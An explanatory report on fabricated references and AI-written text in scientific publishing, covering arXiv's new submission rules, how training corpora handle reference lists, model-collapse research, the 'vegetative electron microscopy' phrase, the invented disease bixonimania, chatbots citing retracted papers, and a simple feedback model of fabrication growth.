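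Zhao and colleagues compared 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected with the accepted ones. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts, but 78.8% of the fabricated references were in accepted manuscripts. These figures imply that the rejected manuscripts held roughly 6% of all submitted references and 21% of the fabricated ones. The moderators reject papers for other flaws, and papers with those flaws tend to contain more fabrications.

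Journals remove an even smaller share of fabricated references than preprint moderation does. The team traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their journal versions, where 85.3% of the fabricated references remained. This excludes preprints that no journal accepted, so editors may have stopped more than the other 14.7%. If both rates applied to the same manuscripts, about two thirds of the fabricated references (0.788 × 0.853) would survive both moderation and journal publication. A journal's standing makes little difference except at the extremes of the impact ranking. Across the broad middle, rates in PMC fluctuated between 0.11% and 0.24% with no clear trend.

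Fabricated references rarely attract attention after publication. According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, publishers had not responded to 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers at the time of the Lancet audit. They had had little time to act on the newest papers, and they probably did not know about most of the fabrications until the audit found them. The figure is therefore better evidence of how rarely fabrications are noticed than of how publishers respond to known ones.

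Experts disagree about when journals should retract papers with fabricated references. Retraction Watch reports that Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of JAMA and JAMA Pediatrics, want journals to retract any paper that has one. Topaz and David Resnik, an integrity researcher at the US National Institutes of Health, would base the decision on how much the paper's results depend on the reference. Under their rule, most affected papers would probably need only a correction, since 91% have just one or two fabricated references. Neither a correction nor a retraction changes the copies that corpus builders have already downloaded.

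### arXiv's new rules and the growth in submissions

arXiv has tightened its rules four times in about a year, as Gault (2026) recounts for the news site 404 Media. In late 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science. In January 2026 it began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, where an academic email address had previously been enough. In May it announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. Since 1 October, each submitter may send in only two new papers a month and have no more than three under consideration at once.

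Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that the one-year ban requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Such evidence includes references to non-existent papers and leftover notes to the author, such as a reminder to replace placeholder figures with actual results. An algorithm flags suspect papers, and readers can report others. Coauthors normally share responsibility, although arXiv would let a collaboration of thousands identify the member at fault. After the ban ends, arXiv may still ask an author for peer-reviewed work, typically three papers, before lifting all restrictions.

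This high threshold protects authors who have merely garbled a reference, but it also makes the rule easier to evade. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Sigurðsson himself says that detection tools soon become outdated as AI changes and authors react. The data from Zhao and colleagues end in August 2025, before any of these measures, so the data can't show whether arXiv now stops more than a fifth of fabricated references.

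The October limit is a response to the volume of submissions. Writing for arXiv in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) explains that submissions rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. arXiv also received almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blames a relatively small proportion of authors who submit many low-quality papers.

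*Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?* (Contaldi, 2026) found that prolific authors explain only a small part of the growth. Contaldi fitted a growth trend to the monthly counts and searched for points where the growth rate changed. Papers outside computer science increased by about 8% a year from 2022 to November 2025, the usual rate for arXiv, so the spread of chatbots had no visible effect on their number. The growth rate rose in early 2026, a few months after the release of models that can work through long tasks on their own. From December 2025 to September 2026, the number of these papers was 17% above the trend.

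Mathematics grew most, from 3,945 papers in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later. About two thirds of this growth came from more authors and only 18% from higher output per author. The new limit could have held back at most 23.5% of the September 2026 papers, the share with an author on three or more papers that month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, with the limit in force. That was 52% more than in October 2025.

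Contaldi counted papers without trying to detect AI use or judge quality, and an unrelated change in early 2026 could have produced the same pattern. But the paper is itself an example of how quickly authors can now work. Under Contaldi's direction, Claude Opus 5.5 retrieved the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft in under four hours.

More submissions mean more fabricated references unless the rate per paper falls. The mix of authors is also changing. In the first nine months of 2026, single-author papers rose by about 70% over the previous year in both mathematics and condensed matter physics. Zhao and colleagues found the highest rates of fabricated references among single authors and small teams. If that is still true, fabricated references will have grown faster than submissions.

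### Invented works in Google Scholar

Google Scholar can create an entry for a fabricated reference from the paper that cites it. An author who later searches for the title finds the entry, assumes the work exists and cites it too. Such entries have multiplied since 2024 in all four collections that Zhao and colleagues studied.

These entries make later checks less sensitive. Suppose the true rate of fabrication stays constant while the share of fabricated references with a Google Scholar entry rises from 5% to 30%. A checker that accepts any entry as proof that a reference is real could catch 95% of the fabrications at first but only 70% later. The measured rate would fall by about a quarter, so the literature would seem to be improving. Requiring three citing papers, as Zhao and colleagues did, delays this problem but doesn't prevent it, since authors often copy references from earlier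 papers.

Fabricated references also distort citation counts. The names in them are 22% less likely than names in real references to match an existing researcher. The researchers who do match had published 69% more papers and had 58% more citations than those named in comparable real references. If an index counts the fabricated references, it credits already prominent researchers with citations to work they never did. Real citations can also promote bad papers. A Retraction Watch reader noticed that the Lancet audit gave one of the affected papers its first citation by citing it as an example.

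### How papers become training text

Corpus builders download whole collections of papers and also gather copies from journals' and authors' websites through web crawls, which save pages automatically. The main collections are arXiv's source files, PMC, and S2ORC, a large set of Semantic Scholar papers that software has converted from PDFs.

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) drew on all three to build an eight-terabyte corpus of openly licensed text. They converted the papers to plain text and filtered out documents that were toxic, not in English or contained many scanning errors. They also deleted boilerplate and contact details, then removed duplicates, which they defined as documents that share more than 90% of their 20-word sequences.

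None of these filters tests whether a statement is true. The filter for scanning errors rejects text with improbable words, but fabricated text usually consists of probable ones. Kandpal and colleagues also left out datasets generated by language models, but this doesn't exclude papers written with a chatbot, which are collected as ordinary papers.

Removing duplicates doesn't help much either. *K2-V2* (2025) describes the training data of an open model. The developers started with 48.8 billion documents and discarded 17% as exact copies. They then kept one document from each group of near-copies, preferring curated collections to the web and newer versions to older ones. This can replace a flawed preprint with its corrected version, if the collection includes the correction. But the process compares whole documents, so if ten different papers cite the same fabricated work, all ten mentions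 remain.

The K2-V2 corpus contains about 107 billion words from papers and abstracts, less than 2% of the words in all its sources. These include 55 billion from the full texts in S2ORC, 24 billion from PMC and 11 billion from arXiv. Its paper collections end in late 2023, before fabricated references began to rise steeply, and Kandpal and colleagues collected their data in late 2024. Most fabrications from 2025 and 2026 can therefore affect only more recent corpora.

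### Whether reference lists survive

Several teams have described what they do with reference lists. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues took 2.5% of the training text for Meta's first LLaMA models from arXiv (*LLaMA*, 2023). *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) presents a corpus for medical models. *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026) uses arXiv papers from 2006 to January 2026, including papers from the period when fabrication grew fastest.

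| Corpus | Source of papers | Treatment of references |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | arXiv | Bibliography removed, along with everything before the first section |
| K2-V2 | arXiv | Reference lists removed |
| K2-V2 | S2ORC full texts | Only title, abstract, section text and metadata extracted |
| K2-V2 | PMC | No removal described |
| *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* | S2ORC and supplementary sources | References and web addresses removed by pattern matching |
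| *Unfolding Scientific Papers* | arXiv | Reference lists and citation markers removed |

All three teams that describe their handling of arXiv papers removed the reference lists. Zhao and colleagues warn that future models will learn today's fabricated references because developers train on the same open collections. That warning is probably too strong for arXiv, because developers tend to discard the reference lists that Zhao and colleagues audited. It is more plausible for PMC, which accounted for 64% of the fabricated references in their August 2025 estimate. The K2-V2 developers converted PMC's files with a general-purpose program and mention no step that would have removed the lists. Reference lists can also enter training data through web crawls, because journals usually print them below the article.

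Removing a paper's reference list leaves the claims that the references supported. Suppose a paper states that a drug halves mortality and cites a non-existent trial. If the sentence names the trial's supposed authors, their names stay in the training text with the claim. If it uses a numbered citation, the claim stays without a usable source. The process used in *Unfolding Scientific Papers* also deletes figures but keeps tables, so it would remove a fake image but keep a table of invented results. Removing reference lists therefore removes the kind of fabrication that researchers have measured best but leaves the kinds they have hardly measured.

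Deleting reference lists also makes the remaining fabrications harder to find. A corpus builder could look up every reference and exclude papers that cite several nonexistent works, but only before deleting the lists. None of the teams describes such a check.

### Commercial corpora

Touvron and colleagues noted in 2023 that most existing models relied on data that was either not public or poorly documented, with descriptions as brief as "Books – 2TB". Developers of the leading commercial models still don't publish their corpora. Outsiders can't see which papers a corpus includes, whether its builders kept the reference lists, how they handled retracted papers, or how many times each source was used in training.

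Developers have commercial and legal reasons to keep their training data secret. Kandpal and colleagues explain that training on unlicensed text limits developers' ability to share their data, and that copyright complaints forced the Pile, an earlier public corpus, offline. Because of this secrecy, the estimates below apply to a hypothetical corpus of typical size.

### How much of a corpus is fabricated

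Zhao and colleagues' estimate of 146,932 fabricated references in 2025 allows a rough calculation. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a reference takes up about 40 of them:

146,932 references × 40 tokens ≈ 6 million tokens

In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, that is 0.00004%, or one token in 2.5 million. Some corpora are larger. Kandpal and colleagues mention that Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, a small model from 2025, was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

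The 0.00004% estimate assumes that the corpus includes every fabricated reference once. Removing reference lists would lower it. Counting literature outside the four collections would raise it, as would repeating text, which developers often do with text they consider good. Kandpal and colleagues set a target of up to six repetitions for each trillion tokens of training. But even ten times as many fabricated references, each repeated six times, would make up only about 0.002% of the corpus.

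Such a small share can still matter, because what a model learns about a narrow topic depends mainly on the text about that topic. The 18 fabricated references in the urology paper from the Lancet audit, all on one narrow surgical subject, amount to about 720 tokens, or one in 20 billion. But if the corpus contained only 200 other references to work on that operation, the fabricated ones would make up 8% of the total (18 of 218). A single false statement in one paper could also be all that the corpus contains about some detail of the operation.

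Fabrications are probably more concentrated in less studied topics. In the experiment by Linardon and colleagues, GPT-4o invented references far more often for the less studied disorders. Invented text may therefore make up the largest share of writing on topics that have the least genuine text.

Published papers are probably not the largest source of fabrications in training corpora. Developers also deliberately add synthetic text, which they generate with models. K2-V2's developers had a small language model write questions and answers about web documents, which added roughly 255 billion words. Another model judged that, on average, a document fully supported more than 95% of the question-answer pairs written about it. The developers also read some of the pairs and found that the worst contained made-up answers.

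If 4% of the added text was unsupported, it would amount to about 10 billion words, more than 2,000 times as many as in all the fabricated references of 2025. This comparison is rough because an unsupported answer can still be true and the judging model makes mistakes. But the gap is so wide that unsupported synthetic text is very likely a larger source of fabrication than published reference lists for a corpus like this one.

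### AI-written text on the open web

AI-written text in papers is also far more common than fabricated references. The Lancet audit covered 2.47 million papers in just over three years, or about 790,000 a year. Holzwarth and colleagues put the median length of a PMC paper at 5,156 words and estimated that 40% of passages had some AI assistance in December 2025. At that rate, a year of papers would contain about 1.6 billion words in assisted passages, or about 2 billion tokens. That is about 350 times as many tokens as the fabricated references contain, but only 0.014% of a 15-trillion-token corpus.

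Most training text comes from the web. Two sets of crawled web pages made up 82% of the LLaMA training mix, for example. In 2025, the search-marketing company Graphite published *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, for which it ran a commercial detector on 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It counted an article as AI-generated if the detector attributed more than half of the text to AI. The AI-generated share of new articles reached about half by late 2024 and then levelled off.

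In Graphite's own tests, the detector flagged 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed 0.6% of articles that Graphite had generated with GPT-4o. Adjusting for these error rates with the Rogan-Gladen correction lowers a flagged share of 50% to 48%. The larger uncertainty is whether the detector works as well on text from other models and on text that people have edited. It may not, since the share of rewritten abstracts that Pangram missed in Nakajima and Mizuno's test varied widely from model to model.

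For *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content*, Ahrefs examined 900,000 pages that appeared in April 2025, one per website. Its own detector found some AI text in 74% of them but classed only 2.5% as entirely AI-written. As with scientific papers, the estimate depends heavily on whether a page with a little AI text counts as AI content. Neither company checked whether the text was true.

These figures describe new pages, but a corpus also contains pages from many earlier years. The crawls used for LLaMA date from 2020 or earlier, and those used for K2-V2 end in 2024, so AI-written text makes up much less than half of either corpus. The share will rise as developers add newer crawls, unless they filter out AI-written text. Quality filters may not remove it. The K2-V2 developers selected the best 22% of their web documents partly by features such as headings, lists and tables, and AI-written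 articles often have many of these.

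## What fabricated and AI-written text does to later models

AI-written text in a training corpus can harm later models in two ways. It can make their output less varied, because a model tends to underrepresent whatever was rare in its training text. This effect, called model collapse, can happen even if every sentence in the corpus is true. AI-written text can also teach a model particular falsehoods, such as that a made-up disease is real. Collapse depends on how much of the whole corpus is AI-written, but a falsehood can do harm if it is common in the text on its narrow topic.

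### How variety disappears

A model trained on another model's output gets only a sample of what that model could have written. Suppose a topic comes up in one document out of 10,000, and a model writes 10,000 documents for its successor. The chance that none of them covers the topic is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If that happens, the successor never learns about the topic and can't pass it on. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed that if each model copies the frequencies in its sample exactly and is trained on no other data, the rarest items tend to vanish first, and eventually the models produce only a single item.

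A bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, shows how fast variety can disappear. Each generation draws n numbers from the previous generation's curve and fits a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. It comes out slightly too low on average, because a sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one:

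expected variance in the next generation = (1 − 1/n) × variance now

With n = 100, each generation keeps 99% of the previous generation's variance on average, so after 100 generations an average of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original variance is left. Most chains keep less, typically only about 13%, because a few chains whose curves happened to widen pull the average up.

Statisticians can remove the bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. The variance then stays the same on average, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that in any single chain it still shrinks towards zero. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but falls outweigh rises of the same percentage. For example, a 50% fall followed by a 50% rise leaves only 75%. With n = 100, a typical chain keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 generations, compared with 13% when dividing by n. *A Probabilistic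 Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), which treats the process as a random walk of the model's parameters, likewise finds that biased estimation speeds up collapse. Over the same 100 generations, the mean typically drifts by about one original standard deviation.

Variance shrinks much more slowly with larger samples. If each generation drew a million numbers, 100 generations would remove about 0.01% of the expected variance. Training corpora contain trillions of tokens, so common patterns should survive many generations. Variety would disappear first in minor research topics, which may have only a few hundred documents each.

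### Replacing old data or adding to it

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model, OPT-125m, which has 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Leading models are thousands of times larger. The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m (trained the finished model further) on a small collection of Wikipedia articles. They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model predict the 64 tokens that follow each block. To make the next generation, they fine-tuned the original model on these predictions.

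The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Training on the real articles lowered it from 115 to 34. In later generations trained only on generated text, perplexity was 20 to 28 points higher, so those models still learned part of the task. When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original articles at each generation, performance declined only slightly. The generated text became more predictable overall, but it also included strange passages that the first model would never have produced. By the fifth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to text about translations into more than 100 languages.

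The researchers generated text with beam search, which probably made the loss of variety worse. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation, so it discards unusual wording before the next model trains on the text.

A larger objection is that developers don't normally throw away old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained chains of language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on short children's stories. In some chains, each model's output replaced the previous training data, while in others the researchers added it to all the earlier data. Prediction error rose from generation to generation when they replaced the data, but stayed the same or fell when they added to it. Image generators did slightly worse. Their error rose slowly even with accumulated data, and the faces they generated lost details such as glasses.

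Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression, where they could calculate the error exactly. The first model's error is σ²d/(T − d − 1), where σ² is the variance of the noise, d is the number of input variables and T is the number of examples added in each round. If each round replaces the data, every round adds the same amount of error. If data accumulate, the examples from round i make up only 1/i of the total when they first enter training. Their noise shifts the fitted model by 1/i as much, and the squared error grows by only 1/i²:

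error after n rounds = first model's error × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The next table compares the error after 100 rounds with the first model's error. The last row assumes that T is much larger than d.

| Training data in each round | Error after 100 rounds (first model = 1) |
|---|---|
| New synthetic data replace the old | 100 |
| Synthetic data replace the old, but the dataset grows each round | 5.2 |
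| Synthetic data join all earlier data | 1.63 |
| Only real data, with the same total amount | about 0.01 |

Adding to the old data keeps the error from growing without limit, but after 99 rounds of synthetic data the final model is somewhat worse than the first. The same amount of real data would have cut the error by a factor of about 100. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) similarly criticizes accumulation because it can produce a worse model than real data alone, even though it keeps the error bounded.

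The result also depends on the type of model. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) studies maximum likelihood estimation with accumulating data. Under standard statistical assumptions, models avoid collapse even as the real share of the data approaches zero, as long as each round contains enough examples. The paper also constructs cases without those assumptions in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast. These cases show that accumulating data doesn't always prevent collapse, but because the paper describes them as artificial, they don't show that real language models are at risk.

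### Small amounts of synthetic text

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues. They found that even if only 1% of the training data is synthetic, a larger dataset may stop improving the model. Their proof also uses regression, with a fixed share p of synthetic examples that follow a slightly different rule from the real ones. The fitted model settles on a compromise, a fraction p of the way from the real rule to the synthetic one. More data makes the compromise more precise but doesn't move it, so some error always remains:

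remaining error ≈ p² × error of a model trained only on synthetic data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that keeps growing over the generations, while Dohmatob and colleagues define it as error that stops falling as the dataset grows. As the table above illustrates, when data accumulates along a chain of models, error can stop falling without growing indefinitely.

The remaining error can also be tiny. Because the formula squares the share, 1% synthetic data leaves a ten-thousandth of the error that purely synthetic data would cause, while 30% leaves 9%. *Context Collapse* (2026), which includes a short survey of the debate, gives the harmful share as 0.1% instead of 1%, but the theory has no threshold, since any fixed share leaves some error. Fabricated references, at about 0.00004% of a typical corpus, would leave less than a trillionth of that error. If published AI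 text causes collapse, it will be through the much larger volume of AI-written web pages.

The theory assumes that the synthetic share stays fixed as the dataset grows and that the synthetic data don't improve. Dohmatob and colleagues found that larger models are generally harmed more if the synthetic data differ a lot from the real data, although the harm may lessen again for very large models. They confirmed the main results in experiments with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, trained on simple stories.

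A much larger experiment suggests that the kind of synthetic text matters as much as the amount. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared unfiltered web pages with two kinds of synthetic text written by a small open model: web pages rewritten in a clearer style or as questions and answers, and textbook chapters generated from keywords and outlines.

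Rewritten pages caused no visible harm. When the dataset was large, models trained on one third rewritten and two thirds ordinary pages reached the same prediction error five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. But models trained only on textbooks predicted other text notably worse than models trained on ordinary web pages, and models trained on two thirds textbooks also did worse. With one third textbooks, the models overtook those trained on web pages after about 20 billion tokens, but this advantage seemed to shrink in larger models.

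Rewriting keeps most of what a person wrote, which may be why it does less damage. AI-assisted papers probably include both kinds of text. A finished draft polished by a chatbot is like a rewritten page, while a paper generated from a short prompt is more like the synthetic textbooks. Most authors who disclose AI use say they used it to edit language, so much of the AI-assisted text in journals may do little harm to later models.

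Kang and colleagues tested only one generation, so their results can't show whether small losses add up over many generations. They also used unfiltered web pages for comparison, which makes any cleaned-up text look better. They measured average prediction error on 15 collections of text, which would hardly change if a model lost a few obscure topics.

Most theories also follow a single chain of models, each trained on the previous one's output. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) points out that thousands of models train on shared corpora and add their own output to them, and it treats this exchange like the spread of a disease. This is more realistic, but the analysis is stylised and doesn't establish how fast contamination spreads between real systems.

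### A nonsense phrase that models learned

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" appears in about two dozen scientific papers, though no such technique exists. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, a Russian chemist noticed it in 2022 and told Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates suspicious papers. Magazinov suggested that it came from a 1959 article printed in two columns. "Vegetative" ends a line in the left column, directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, and software that ignored the gap between the columns would join them.

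Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the phrase to scans of two papers from the 1950s. It reappeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably because of a translation error, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. The researchers gave several models snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3, released in 2020, consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. By comparing what is known about the models' training data, the researchers identified the web archive Common Crawl as the most likely source.

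This is good evidence that GPT-3 learned the phrase in training, because it had no web search. The source is less certain, because GPT-2 and BERT are also much smaller than GPT-3 and could have seen the phrase without learning it. Completing a passage from a 1950s paper is also an easier test than writing about microscopy from scratch, since the passage may prompt the model to recall the scan. The test doesn't show how often a model would use the phrase in a new manuscript.

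Evidence that models then spread the phrase to new papers is weaker. Most of the papers Magazinov found had authors from Iran, where the translation error could have occurred repeatedly. The paper that first attracted attention matched a 2022 advertisement for paid authorship, so paper mills may also have copied the phrase from one manuscript to another. Magazinov suspects that a model produced the phrase and a network of fraudulent authors plagiarised it.

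Such a phrase can survive when publishers defend it. Elsevier first said the phrase was a short way of saying "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper in question had used it for cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction.

### A fake disease that chatbots found

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens, and described it in two blog posts and two preprints. The preprints thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one stated that the entire paper was made up. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that by April 2024, answers from Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition"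 and answers from Google's Gemini explained its cause. Some users had named the disease, but others had asked only about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström attributes the chatbots' answers about the invented disease mainly to training data from Common Crawl. That is unlikely for the earliest answers, because the first blog post appeared in mid-March 2024 and developers usually need months to collect a corpus, train a model and release it. The chatbots most likely found the posts by searching the web. Osmanovic Thunström also mentions that chatbots take in live information from the internet. She had expected so few mentions to have no effect, but a search engine can find a unique word even if only one page contains it.

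A falsehood that a chatbot finds by searching is easier to correct than one it learned in training. If the page disappears or a better one explains the hoax, the next search can return a different answer. After news reports about the experiment in April 2026, several chatbots started giving correct answers. A falsehood learned in training stays in the model until developers retrain the model or override the falsehood. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", for example, persisted through several generations of models.

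Researchers can separate what a model learned in training from what it found through search by switching off search. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) presents about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles that models wrote entirely from memory, and reports claim-by-claim checks of a sample. If an invented disease appeared in one of these articles, the model would have either learned it in training or made it up. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by checking whether the name appears in older documents.

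A peer-reviewed paper also cited one of the bixonimania preprints and described the disease as an emerging condition. The journal retracted the paper in March 2026. Osmanovic Thunström believes the paper made chatbots more likely to present the disease as real. If the authors learned of bixonimania from a chatbot, this would be a complete feedback loop, but they may have found the preprint themselves.

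### How often a model must see a falsehood

Neither case shows how many times a falsehood must appear in a corpus before a model learns it. The bixonimania answers probably came from search, and nobody knows how many copies of the scanned papers GPT-3 saw. But the proof by Kalai and colleagues implies that models can't be relied on to remember arbitrary facts that appear only once in the training text. The same should apply to an invented reference that appears in one paper, since nothing in the text marks it as false.

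Falsehoods are more dangerous when many documents repeat them. A model learns an invented reference more easily if other authors copy it, if duplicate copies of the paper containing it are not removed from the training data, or if developers train on the same scientific text several times.

Even a forgotten fabrication could slightly reinforce a pattern. A model trained on many invented titles credited to a prominent researcher, for example, may become more likely to credit that researcher with another. But models trained on genuine references already combine familiar names and titles into false ones, so a few fabricated examples probably change little.

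### Answers based on retracted papers

One way to study how models use claims that the literature has already rejected is to ask them about retracted papers. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) turned the conclusion of each of 93 retracted stem cell papers into a question of the form "Which study concludes that ...?". They put the questions to three chatbots and recorded whether each answer relied on the retracted paper and whether it mentioned the retraction.

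| Model | Answers based on a retracted paper | Answers that mentioned the retraction | Answers with an invented reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 74 | 46 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 69 | 32 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 1 | 0 | 82 |

ChatGPT gave no warning in over a third of its answers that relied on a retracted paper, and Grok gave none in more than half. The paper's figures are not fully consistent, as its text also gives 47 for ChatGPT's warnings and 53 for Grok's use of retracted papers. DeepSeek almost never used a retracted paper because it usually invented a reference instead. None of the models wrongly described any of the 20 comparison papers as retracted.

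Each question asked for a particular study, so naming the retracted paper was correct, and the mistake was leaving out the retraction. These numbers therefore don't show how often people get answers based on retracted papers in ordinary use. The study also doesn't distinguish answers that came from training data from answers found by search. ChatGPT supplied links to some of the comparison papers, which suggests that it was searching at least part of the time. When a model answers without searching, it may have no record of the retraction, because its training data can include a copy of the paper from before the journal withdrew it.

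### A simple feedback model

If fabricated material in published papers leads to more fabrications, the total could keep growing even if authors started no new ones. A simple equation illustrates this:

next year's fabricated share = a + b × this year's fabricated share

Here a is the share of references that are newly fabricated, for example because a model invents them from familiar names. The second term counts fabrications that exist only because of earlier ones. If b is 0.3, every 100 fabricated references published this year cause 30 next year that would not otherwise have appeared.

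If b is below 1, the share settles where the two sides of the equation are equal:

long-run share = a / (1 − b)

With a = 0.2% and b = 0.3, that is 0.29%, so feedback raises the result less than 50% above the rate of fresh fabrication. The table starts from zero, keeps a at 0.2% and varies b.

| b | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20% | 0.20% | 0.20% | 0.20% |
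| 0.3 | 0.20% | 0.29% | 0.29% | 0.29% |
| 0.9 | 0.20% | 0.82% | 1.30% | 2.00% |
| 1.0 | 0.20% | 1.00% | 2.00% | Keeps growing |
| 1.1 | 0.20% | 1.22% | 3.19% | Keeps growing faster |

The number b works like the reproduction number of an epidemic, which is the average number of people each patient infects. If b is 1 or more, each fabrication leads to at least one more on average, and the share rises until something outside the equation stops it. The values of a and b are illustrative, not estimates. The real process is also less uniform, because search can return a fabrication within weeks, while training may take a year or more to pass it on.

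We can't estimate b from the growth in fabricated references so far, because a was rising too. In the Lancet audit, the share of affected papers rose about sixfold between 2023 and 2025. If a had stayed constant and fabrication had started from zero in 2023, the equation would require a b of about 1.8, which would mean explosive growth. But over the same period, the estimated share of AI-assisted biomedical papers quadrupled and search tools that supply references became common. These changes increased fresh fabrication, so the calculation greatly overstates b.

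Timing is better evidence. The steep rise in fabricated references began in mid-2024, and the models available then could have learned only from text collected earlier. Fabricated references were still rare in 2023, so training on them can't have caused much of the rise. Many developers also delete the reference lists from arXiv papers before training. The part of b that comes from training has probably been close to zero for references so far. It may be higher for false claims in the body of a paper, which this cleaning doesn't remove.

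The part that comes from search and copying may be larger. Authors and search-equipped models can both pick up invented works from Google Scholar's growing number of entries for them. Researchers could estimate this part by checking how many of one year's fabricated references had already appeared in earlier papers:

b from repetition ≈ repeated share of next year's fabrications × (next year's rate / this year's rate)

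If 5% of next year's fabricated references were repeats and the overall rate doubled, b would be about 0.1. This estimate could be too high, because two authors may independently get the same invention from the same model, or a model may repeat an old fabrication where it would otherwise have made up a new one. It could also be too low, because it misses new fabrications that earlier ones inspired. Still, an audit that recorded repeats would estimate b far better than another growth curve would.

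Feedback can also be much stronger in a small field, even when the average is low. If a topic has only a few genuine papers, an invented one can appear near the top of every search, and an author who trusts it may publish a paper that later searches also return. Bixonimania is an extreme example because every source on it was fake at first.

### Search, reference checks and filtering

Models with search usually invent fewer references, which lowers a, but they can also pick up invented works from search results, which raises b. If search cut a from 0.2% to 0.1% but raised b from 0.3 to 0.65, the long-run share would stay at 0.29%. The rise since mid-2024 suggests that these tools have so far added more fabricated references than they have prevented. Later tools could avoid many non-existent references by opening each source before citing it, although they could still misread a real paper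 or cite a fake one that they find.

Reference checkers can reduce both a and b. If journals caught half of all fabricated references before publication, the equation would become

next year's share = 0.5 × (a + b × this year's share)

With a = 0.2% and b = 0.3, the long-run share would fall from 0.29% to 0.12%, a drop of more than half, because each fabrication that a journal stops can't cause others. If the checker accepted every invented work that already had a database entry, it would catch fresh fabrications but miss copied ones, and the long-run share would be 0.14%. Flagging references for review if they appear only in other papers' reference lists would avoid some of this loss. Journals would also need people to look up the flagged references, since most flags from current tools are false alarms.

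Developers can filter their training data, but filtering works best for known errors. Snoswell and colleagues note that a keyword search could remove "vegetative electron microscopy", although it would also remove articles that warn about the phrase. A keyword search can't find a nonsense phrase that nobody has noticed yet.

Filtering out all AI-written text would be less precise. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, 2026) presents a method for detecting synthetic text in a corpus without knowing which model wrote it. Myakala tested it for false alarms on naturally repetitive human writing, such as legal documents, clinical text and computer code. In a small training experiment, contamination did not reduce the model's accuracy, so the filter had no damage to repair. Removing more text than was synthetic also risked harming the model.

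If 77% of biomedical papers from 2025 had some AI assistance, a filter that removed every assisted paper would discard most of that year's biomedical research, although very few of those papers appear to contain a fabricated reference. Removing only the papers that cite several non-existent works would keep nearly all of that research.
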